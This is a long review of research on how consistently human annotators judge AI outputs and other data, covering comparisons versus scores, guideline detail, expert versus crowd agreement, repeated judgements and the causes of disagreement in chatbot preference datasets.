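In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts made aesthetic judgements both by comparing items and by scoring them one at a time, and they agreed more when comparing. The correlation between each expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. The experts used the scoring scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores at the extremes, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons avoid these differences. The correlations describe whole rankings, in which errors on single judgements partly cancel out, so they are compatible with the students' weak agreement on individual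 items.

Comparing outputs can also be quicker than scoring them and match their intended quality more closely, although this is separate from whether annotators agree. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. For each task, a language model had been instructed to write excellent, good and intermediate versions. A lawyer either compared the versions in pairs or scored each one against a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. The lawyers favoured the version of higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons. When they used the rubric, they scored that version higher in only 54.2% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance, and took more than twice as long.

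However, the better version was almost always the longer one. Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again after replacing the weaker version with a new one that was longer than the excellent version. The excellent version's share of the votes fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Much of the apparent advantage of comparing versions may therefore have come from length, which is easy to see. The drop does not prove that the lawyers were biased towards length, because the longer replacements may have contained more useful analysis.

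A shared preference for long documents could also explain some of the lawyers' agreement with one another. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others in 66.2% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues could not compare agreement across the two formats because the lawyers seldom saw identical documents.

### Open questions and detailed rules

The clearest evidence that instructions affect agreement comes from a study of hate speech labelling. Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave their personal view, one applied detailed guidelines, and one applied only a short definition of hate speech.

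| Question | Guidance | Average pairwise agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria for hate speech | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria for hate speech | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators asked to apply only a short definition agreed as little as those asked for their own view, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided their members. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance fall back on their own opinions. A change in class balance does not explain the higher kappa in the group with detailed guidelines, since the figures imply that the rarer label made up about 17% of that group's labels and about 20% in the other two.

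Developers who define a standard in only a sentence or two may therefore be collecting annotators' personal opinions when they think the annotators are applying their policy.

Evidence on generated text is weaker. *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, reports an alpha of 0.75 among reviewers who used a refined set of criteria, compared with 0.32 in an earlier project, LENS, which used the original criteria. The difference is in the same direction as the hate speech result, but the two projects used different reviewers and texts, so the refined criteria may account for only part of it.

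Rules can also change which answer people choose. For *RubricBench* (2026), annotators picked the better of two outputs under rubrics written by people and under rubrics written by Google's Gemini model. Their choices matched the benchmark's own labels 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with Gemini's. The paper attributes the drop to the poor quality of the generated rubrics. The 92% also partly reflects whether the human rubrics and the labels apply the same standard.

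Unlike Röttger and colleagues' hate speech study, neither project randomly assigned people to vague or detailed instructions and compared their agreement on the same outputs. Coyne's suggestion that unclear instructions cause much of the disagreement in work on human feedback is plausible but has little direct support.

### Experts and crowdworkers

Replacing crowdworkers with experts usually raises agreement, but the size of the increase depends on the question. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 text conversations in which one person shared a personal problem and another offered support. Three experts and a group of crowdworkers answered the same 21 questions about empathy. Across the questions, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the experts' median rating and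 the crowd.

One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treats a personal difficulty as something everyone goes through. Of four crowdworkers, one also called it dismissive, but the others called it validating, a sign of understanding and an encouragement to say more. The last reading is hard to defend, since the remark contains no question. It is less clear whether the remark is validating, because a person in distress might take comfort from it.

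The experts agreed most about behaviour visible in the text. Median kappa was 0.77 on whether the supporter gave practical advice and 0.76 on whether they explored the other person's experiences, but only 0.29 on whether a response communicated an understanding of those experiences. The experts had little or no training on the questions, so practice with a fuller coding scheme might have raised all three figures.

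Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from some of the people who had received the support. On six of nine questions, crowdworkers agreed with the recipients more than experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The crowdworkers may have understood better how support feels to an ordinary person. Or crowdworkers and recipients may both have rated generously, since crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. A developer who wants to know whether users feel understood therefore cannot assume that the group whose members agree more with each other gives the better answer.

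Ratings of chatbot replies show a similar gap. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had two clinically trained annotators rate 60 replies to people who had posted about their problems on Reddit. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user, 0.69 for how far it offered another way to see the situation, and only 0.40 for how far it endorsed the user's own account of events. Among 94 members of the public, a comparable coefficient was below 0.30 for the first two qualities and 0.08 for endorsement. By majority vote, the public recognised 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both trained annotators had identified.

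Much of the public's disagreement seems to have been individual error, because their average ratings agreed with the experts' more closely than their individual ratings agreed with one another. On endorsement, the public's average and the experts' average had a kappa of 0.41, about the same as between the two experts, although averaging both sets of ratings inflates this figure. The public also used a simplified rubric, so the experiment changed both the instructions and the annotators' expertise.

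Nakamura and colleagues avoided this problem by giving 165 crowdworkers the same codebook their political science coders used. The crowdworkers still agreed with the coders less than the coders agreed with one another, on both the more and the less reliable tasks. The gap may reflect differences in knowledge, effort or both.

Experts still disagree when they judge open-ended work. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and all three agreed on 57.8% of them. Agreement was higher on law and regulation (kappa 0.50) than on daily life (0.37) or the arts (0.35). Specialists can check a point of law, whereas knowing more about the arts need not make two critics' tastes more similar.

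### Discussion between annotators

If people disagree because one of them missed something, discussion should help them agree. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues tested this in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018) with 316 crowdworkers and two classification tasks. In one, workers decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, and all the reviews had split earlier annotators three to two. In the other, workers had a written definition and decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place.

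After labelling on their own, the workers joined groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. They exchanged arguments by text in two rounds, and then each chose a final label or declared the case irresolvable. Schaekermann and colleagues counted a case as resolved only if all three ended with the same label.

Twenty-five of the sentences about places had known correct answers, and discussion made workers more accurate on them. Smaller comparison groups reconsidered their labels without talking, with or without seeing how others had voted, and showed no detectable improvement. The arguments themselves therefore seem to have helped, beyond any effect of a second look or the pressure of being outvoted. However, Schaekermann and colleagues excluded answers of "irresolvable" from the accuracy scores, which may have removed some of the hardest cases from the discussion condition.

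Before the discussions, workers expected disagreement to have different causes in the two tasks. For places, 49% expected missing context to be a cause and 18% expected contradictory evidence within the review. For sarcasm, the figures were 4% and 43%. Groups were less likely to resolve a case when their members attributed the disagreement to personal taste, contradictory evidence or a fuzzy definition. In the statistical model, if everyone in a group blamed a fuzzy definition, the odds of resolving the case were about a quarter of what they were if nobody did. But members gave these reasons after the discussion, and a group that had failed to agree may have called the case subjective because of that failure.

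Reaching agreement is also poor evidence that a correct answer existed. After controlling for the other factors in the model, groups were no less likely to resolve disagreements about sarcasm than about places, although sarcasm had no formal definition. Schaekermann and colleagues also gave groups a financial reason to converge by offering each worker 50 cents for every case on which the whole group chose the correct answer. Groups were about as likely to end with the initial majority's label as to side with the dissenter or leave the case unresolved, so they did not simply defer to the majority.

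*Judgment Sieve* (2023) separates disagreement caused by ambiguity, which more context can reduce, from disagreement caused by differences in perspective, for which deliberation works better. For example, a worker who does not know whether a reviewer was joking may need to see the reviewer's other posts. If two workers have all the same facts and still define sarcasm differently, more context will not help, and discussion may only show where they differ.

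### Agreement with the rule-writer

Detailed rules raise agreement partly by leaving annotators fewer decisions to make. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) gives a cautionary example from a study of television violence at the University of California, Los Angeles. The researchers focused on getting coders to agree and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a programme of amateur clips, in the same category of violence as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would accept this. If the aim is to learn what viewers regard as violent, coders who use the ordinary meaning of the word would be more informative, even if they agree less.

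Kraus and Kroll argue that how to treat disagreement depends on what is being annotated. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one correct answer, so any disagreement means someone made a mistake. Identifying an object in a photograph needs guidelines and leaves some room for doubt. Recognising sexist language draws on the annotator's own experience and beliefs, and no set of rules can define it completely without departing from how people use the term. For tasks like this, they recommend clear instructions and thorough training, but advise against trying to define every vague concept.

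Röttger and colleagues reply that some tasks call for this replacement of judgement. A social media company that trains a classifier to enforce its content policy wants labels that follow the policy, even from annotators who think it too strict or too lenient. A version of Facebook's guidelines for moderators that leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages. Written rules also let outsiders read the standard and object to it, which they cannot do when the standard lies in the unstated opinions of a few dozen annotators. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that whoever writes the rules may disregard the views of people who had no part in writing them.

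The objection and the reply apply to different uses of the data, which match two of the roles Coyne describes. When annotators extend the designers' judgement, the goal is for them to agree with the rule-writer. When they supply evidence about what a community thinks, detailed guidelines would ruin the data, because 20 people applying one rule reveal little more about public opinion than the rule itself. Chatbot projects often need both kinds of data. A rule can settle whether a reply meets an explicit request, but a rule about tone would hide differences between users.

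Even detailed rules don't cover every case, so annotators sometimes have to use their own judgement, and the final label does not show when they did. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators note which guideline they relied on for each item. If two annotators disagree about an item but cite the same guideline, its wording may be unclear or one of them may have misapplied it. If they cite different guidelines, the rules may conflict. If neither can find a guideline that fits, the developers still have to decide how they want such items labelled.

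## When the same person judges the same item twice

Different causes can produce the same rate of agreement between annotators. Suppose many people compare two chatbot answers, A and B, and two of them picked at random make the same choice 73% of the time, about the rate in OpenAI's early projects. It could be that everyone would choose A after a careful reading, but each person chooses B by mistake 16.1% of the time, at random. Two people then match if both choose A or both choose B, which happens with probability 0.839² + 0.161², or 0.73. The rate would also be 73% if nobody made mistakes, but 83.9% of people firmly preferred A and the rest firmly preferred B.

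Asking each person the same question again distinguishes the two worlds. In the first, people repeat their choice only 73% of the time, because they may make a mistake either time, whereas in the second they always repeat it.

In a third world, nobody has a settled view. Each person decides afresh every time and chooses A 83.9% of the time, perhaps because of a friendly opening line. People then agree with each other 73% of the time and with themselves 73% of the time, as in the world of random slips. Researchers can therefore detect stable differences of opinion by repeating a question, but to distinguish careless answers from those made up on the spot, they need other clues, such as whether people change their answers mostly on difficult items.

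Researchers rarely measure intra-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same judgement when they see an item again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported it, over half of them about machine translation. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found no such data for the human judgements in existing benchmarks of generated text.

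### Answers without opinions

Evidence that some people have no settled view goes back to a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. When people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers were only weakly correlated on several issues, and many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to be answering almost at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes and attribute them to people's wish to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option can dramatically change the distribution of answers.

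The psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme case, the constructed preference. People do care about the considerations involved, but have not weighed them against one another before someone asks. They form a judgement from whatever seems relevant at that moment, so a different wording or format can produce a different answer. In classic experiments, people chose one option over another and then gave the rejected option the higher score. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment also often gave chatbot answers scores that did not match their direct choices.

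Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should treat non-attitudes and constructed preferences differently. A non-attitude contains no information about what a person values, so developers should leave it out of the training data or give it less weight. A constructed preference contains some, because it reflects a consideration the person cares about, but it may not hold in another context.

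### Inconsistent scores in two chatbot datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how common such answers are in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers in conversation, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harm, both on scales of about 100 points. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

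These rates overstate how often people contradicted themselves, because similar prompts can deserve different scores. The 673 pairs of scores in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those seven, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it holds about its pupils. Of the 240 pairs of scores counted as inconsistent, 106 differed in the direction that Ghafouri and colleagues expected. When they later accounted for this direction, they classed 78 of the 673 pairs (11.6%) as strongly inconsistent.

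The other three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of their paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Even this difference may not be instability, because the 91 people who scored both reactor prompts gave the first an average of 79.6 and the second 64.7, so many of them seem to have found the second wording less alarming. Someone who reacts that way every time is consistent, although a developer might want them to score the request the same however it is worded.

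Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical chatbot answers. The other 70 pairs are scores for different answers to the same prompt, which people can reasonably score differently. When Ghafouri and colleagues searched a much wider pool of PRISM scores, the inconsistency rate rose to about 55%, whether they required identical prompts or only loosely similar ones. Variation in the prompts therefore cannot explain the rate, and differences between the answers are the most likely cause.

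The best evidence in PRISM is 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and sorted it by probable cause.

| Probable cause | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 points | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 points | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
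| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 points | An answer that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 points | An answer agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The neutral answer about West could seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another, which fits Slovic's account well. The polite reply to "Hello" is harder to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues call it a non-attitude because they could not imagine a preference that would explain its scores, but a bored annotator moving the slider at random would have produced the same result. The matching also ignored earlier turns in the conversation, which might have affected some scores.

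Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. This does not independently support the classification, because the type of content was one of the factors they used to assign a cause. Only four of the 44 cases concerned ethical or political content, the area that worries them most. Exact repeats in a chat dataset tend to be formulaic, since a long answer on a moral question rarely appears twice word for word.

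Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases also cannot show how often scores are inconsistent. They acknowledge that, for the same reason, they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are among all answers.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the combined verdict. They simulated panels of five PluriHarms annotators who decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful. Leaving out the more inconsistent annotators changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Those annotators had also scored harm 13.2 points lower on average, so including them made the panels less likely to judge a prompt harmful.

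However, this analysis defined inconsistency differently, without using repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, then divided the variance of each person's scores within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the person's scores varied as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

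A high ratio can be a sign of careful work. Two prompts about privacy may differ greatly in how harmful they are, and an annotator who notices this will give them very different scores. An annotator who gives nearly every prompt in a theme the maximum score will look consistent. The filter may therefore have selected strict annotators rather than reliable ones, and a stricter panel would change some verdicts even if its members were no more consistent. In the simulation, using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdicts on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed them on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

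### Studies that repeat the question exactly

Studies that plan their repeats in advance can count consistent answers as well as inconsistent ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains the most direct test of chatbot preferences. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own chat histories, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. The researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially. Three days later, ten participants compared 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

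Participants preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. A change to "about the same" counted as a different choice, so some of the other 32% may reflect only a small change in judgment. With 46 strong preferences and 29 slight ones, the gap between the two rates could be due to chance. The researchers still considered it large enough to discard the slight preferences when they trained and tested their reward model, leaving 291 of the 673 pairs on which participants had expressed a preference.

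In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a much larger study of moral choices, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight attributes, including years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and attributes shuffled. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

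When people answered the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual choice of patient in 6–20% of answers on average. This measure makes people look more consistent than the share of matching answers does. Someone who departs from their usual choice 20% of the time has a 68% chance (0.8² + 0.2²) of giving the same answer twice. At 6%, the chance is 89%. The least stable kidney choices were therefore about as stable as the chatbot preferences.

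People changed their answers least when seven attributes favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and more when the attributes were more evenly balanced. Random slips would affect easy and hard choices about equally, so the pattern suggests that many of the changes came from people who had trouble choosing between the two patients.

Some people also seem to have changed how they decided. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions across sessions. The further apart two sessions were, the less often the predictions matched, whereas random slips would lower agreement by the same amount whatever the interval. Some participants came to rely on fewer attributes as the study went on. They may have reflected on their decisions or looked for a quicker way to finish, but the choices alone do not show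 which. This matters because a developer would want to train on a considered change of mind but not on a shortcut.

When annotators give scores, researchers can compare the average gap between one person's two scores for the same item with the average gap between two people's scores. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score machine translations from 0 to 100 and slipped in duplicates. In the larger of two experiments, a translator's two scores for the same text differed by 8.4 to 14.1 points on average, depending on how many translations appeared on screen at once. Scores from two different translators differed by 17.0 to 20.0 points. The duplicates appeared among other translations of the same document, so translators may have recognised some of them, which would make their scores look more consistent than they were.

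### Repeated judgements in classification tasks

People are also inconsistent when they assign class labels to the same item twice, so the open-endedness of chatbot answers cannot be the only source of instability. Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items for each of four tasks, then label the same items again two weeks later.

| Task | Classes | Agreement between people | Agreement with own earlier label |
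|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 3 | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether a word refers to something | 2 | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Two people labeling the same item disagreed a third of the time, and one person labeling an item twice gave different labels a quarter of the time. People therefore disagreed with themselves about three quarters as often as they disagreed with each other. An earlier study of hate speech labels, in which people on the same crowdsourcing platform relabeled items after a similar period, found a similar rate of self-agreement.

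Abercrombie and colleagues chose items that had divided earlier annotators, so people would probably repeat their labels more often on a random sample. The choice of items also makes it hard to say whether class labels are more stable than preferences. Their 74% is close to the 68% for chatbot answers, but the 74% comes from contested items judged again after two weeks, and the 68% comes from clearly different answers judged again after three days.

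The gap between the last two columns is largest, at 14 percentage points, for judging whether one statement follows from another, which researchers often treat as an objective task. The gap is only 6 points for judging offensive language, which is considered a matter of opinion. In this small sample, people differed more consistently about whether one statement followed from another than about whether language was offensive.

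Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to diagnose individual items. They would consider an item subjective if annotators disagreed with one another but each repeated their own label. If annotators also disagreed with themselves, they would take this as a sign that the item was ambiguous or difficult, or that the annotators were careless. By this rule, 14.5% of the items were subjective and 36.5% were ambiguous or difficult. To check the rule, two researchers read the items and classified each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications showed no significant relationship with either kind of agreement. However, the two researchers barely agreed on some tasks (their agreement coefficients ranged from 0.02 to 0.47), so the check was too unreliable to show that the rule is wrong.

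People can be fairly consistent over much longer periods. Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022), in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, asked annotators to rate, from 0% to 100%, how confident they were that a video frame came from a particular kind of event, such as a wedding. Five months later, five of the most active annotators each scored 60 of their images again. The correlation between a person's two sets of scores averaged 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different people. Scores from different people thus fell 0.327 short of a perfect correlation, while a person's own scores fell 0.212 short, about two-thirds as much. The remaining third of the shortfall between people is consistent with lasting differences, for example in what they know about weddings in other cultures, although five annotators are too few to establish the proportions.

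A judgement can also be more stable in one part than in another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment with one of seven plot functions, such as "disruption" or "negotiation". The expert did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The expert had designed the scheme, so unfamiliarity with it cannot explain the changes.

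In two of the myths, the expert tended to find much the same functions each time but start them one step earlier or later. Kappa counts this as disagreement, although the expert's understanding of the plot may have changed little. Shvets suggests that a gap between stable boundaries and unstable labels could help distinguish human annotations from those of language models, whose repeated readings showed no such regular gap. The study had only one human reader, so the pattern may just be that person's habit.

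### Noise, averaging and inattention

Ghafouri and colleagues consider several replies to their argument, including that statistical models of noise can already handle inconsistent annotators. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual formula for converting a reward model's score gaps into odds of preference, treats someone who chooses A 75% of the time as having a weak preference for A. Developers can extend it to give each annotator their own level of reliability. They accept that this is often a sensible way to treat constructed preferences, but object that the model would treat a person with no view in the same way.

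No noise model can tell random slips from firm opinions if each person judges a single pair once, because both would produce identical data. When each person judges many pairs, a model can do better even without repeated judgments of the same pair, because someone who firmly prefers short answers will show that preference across different prompts.

Averaging over enough people cancels out random errors, but it does not remove an influence that pushes most people the same way. In the random-slips case, the majority of a panel of five would choose the wrong answer only about 3% of the time. The 15-point difference between the two reactor prompts, however, remained after averaging over 91 people, and adding more people would probably not remove it.

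Inattention is the simplest alternative explanation, and a good one for some cases, including the high scores for answers that only repeated the prompt and perhaps many of the 25 that Ghafouri and colleagues call non-attitudes. But it does not seem to explain all of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. The kidney study offers stronger evidence, because everyone in the analysis had passed every attention check and their answers still became less stable as the choices got harder. People who took longer to respond also gave less stable answers, the opposite of what rushing would produce.

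Developers can measure self-agreement in their own data at modest cost. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, five annotators make 2,000 judgements each at 50 cents apiece, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They suggest a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but this is enough to catch only extreme cases. With 20 repeats, someone whose true self-agreement is 74% could easily score from 55% to 93%. The 100 repeats per person in the example would narrow the margin to about 9 points either way. Repeats cannot detect an annotator who misunderstands the question in the same way every time.

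## Studies of why annotators disagree

Asking an annotator the same question again can show that their judgement is stable, but not why they made it. An annotator who twice picks the shorter of two answers may dislike long answers, or may have stopped reading the longer one halfway through both times. To find out why annotators disagree, researchers have read disputed items, asked annotators to explain their labels, and looked for patterns across many annotators and items.

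The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the causes of disagreement by where they arise. The data may be ambiguous, the task may have unclear instructions or a poor interface, and annotators have different preferences and backgrounds and make different mistakes. These causes can combine, as when people from different backgrounds interpret a vague sentence differently. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes annotation errors, which are labels given for invalid reasons such as carelessness or a misunderstood instruction, from human label variation, which comes from real ambiguity or differences between people.

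### Ten causes of opposed preferences

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of why annotators disagree about chatbot answers. Zhang and colleagues tested an assumption behind most reward models, that a dissenting vote is noise, using the individual judgements from two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and called one slightly better, significantly better or tied with the other. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point gap between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

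"Diverging Preferences" classed a pair of answers as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, but excluded pairs on which every verdict was a tie or a slight preference. By this rule, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator significantly preferred one answer and at least one significantly preferred the other. The public release of HelpSteer2 left out items with high disagreement, so developers who used it would have seen less disagreement than there was among the annotators.

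A pair counts as diverging if even one annotator dissents. If all four annotators really preferred the same answer, and each chose the other one by mistake 12% of the time, at least one would dissent on about 40% of pairs. The 39% figure alone is therefore not evidence that tastes differ, so the argument depends on what Zhang and colleagues found when they read the pairs.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to about 160%.

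| Class | Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Level of expertise the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
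| Refusals | Claims that the model is unable to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or otherwise faulty content | 14% | 24% |

One prompt in HelpSteer2 was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer described the server in the first person, and the other printed the program's command prompt and asked what to do next. Both follow the instruction, and only the user knows which one they wanted. A MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was a 356-word list of factors to consider, and the other was a 53-word reply that it depends on the person. Earlier research had found that annotators favour longer answers on average, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals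 often disagree about length.

The causes of disagreement vary with the prompts. MultiPref took some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why disputes over safety were common in MultiPref and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites them as showing that fewer than 25% of the disagreements are pure annotation error. The taxonomy does not support that figure, because its error class covers faults in the answers. Annotators may disagree about a false statement because one of them overlooked it, which is a mistake, or because one noticed it but considered it minor, which may not be.

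The taxonomy also has no category for inattention or a wrong click. Nobody asked the original annotators for their reasons, so when one answer is long and the other short, a researcher can attribute the disagreement to length even if the dissenter pressed the wrong button.

Assigning causes also takes judgement, and the coders did not always agree. Three of the paper's authors independently coded 50 further pairs from each dataset. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as a match. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The coders agreed about causes more than the annotators did about answers, but not enough to make the exact percentages reliable. With samples of 100, a figure of 14% also has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. Agreement about causes can be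 much lower. On some tasks, the two researchers who checked Abercrombie and colleagues' diagnosis of ambiguous items barely agreed.

### Evidence from the annotators' own behaviour

Observing annotators at work avoids some of this guesswork. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked mouse movements to record how annotators read pairs of answers. They tended to skip the later part of an answer, particularly one they went on to reject. This may be sensible, since a bad opening can be reason enough to reject an answer. But an annotator who stops early will miss a false claim near the end, and two annotators who stop at different points have judged different texts. The paper suggests asking comprehension questions about the later part of each answer.

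Other evidence suggests that people weigh qualities differently. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared texts overall and on several separate qualities. Their alpha averaged 0.070, and their raw agreement was barely above the 50% expected by chance. However, for six of the seven, judgements on one of the qualities matched their overall preference fairly closely (kappa between 0.47 and 0.83). Some gave more weight to narrative clarity and others to emotional immediacy. The paper concludes that the annotators followed coherent strategies.

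Random clicking would not produce kappas that high, but snap judgements might. Someone who immediately likes one text may favour it on every quality, so the match could show only that people justify a choice they have already made. Selecting whichever of several qualities best matches each person's choices also inflates the kappas. A stronger test would use each annotator's weights to predict their choices on new pairs.

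### Annotators who review their own labels

For classification, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, had annotators decide which of their own labels were errors. Four annotators, most of them master's students in computational linguistics, labelled 500 items from ChaosNLI, an inference dataset whose labels are "follows", "contradicts" and "neither". They gave each item one or more labels and wrote a sentence explaining each one. At least a month later, the annotators read all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

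Some errors were obvious. One item paired the statement that people in Asia had made little effort to convert the locals, despite the Jesuit presence there, with the question of whether the Jesuits had helped to convert them. An annotator had marked the second as following from the first because both "suggest that the speaker does not understand". All four annotators rejected this explanation on review, including the one who wrote it.

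Other labels were kept even though they conflicted. In one item, the first statement was "The tree-lined avenue extends less than three blocks to the sea", and the second was that the sea was not even three blocks away. The second follows if the speaker is standing on the avenue, but one annotator pointed out that the text does not give the speaker's location. That annotator had chosen both "follows" and "neither" and stood by both.

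| | Before review | Accepted by their own author | Accepted by most of the other annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct labels across the 500 items | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Average labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The annotators' own reviews removed 129 of the 878 distinct labels (14.7%) as errors. This raised alpha by 0.15, a little under a quarter of the distance from 0.35 to perfect agreement, so most of the disagreement on these items was not error by the researchers' definition. The rise to 0.69 is weaker evidence, because removing labels that other annotators reject is bound to make the remaining ones agree more.

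This method can overcount or undercount errors. In one item, annotators compared the statement that newspaper inserts can cost as much as $5 with a text stating that they might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents. One annotator labeled this a contradiction but later rejected their own explanation for the label, so it counts as an error, although two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation. Reading the others' reasons may have changed that annotator's mind about a defensible label. An annotator may also accept a poor explanation on review, because judging whether a reason makes sense is easier than choosing the label again.

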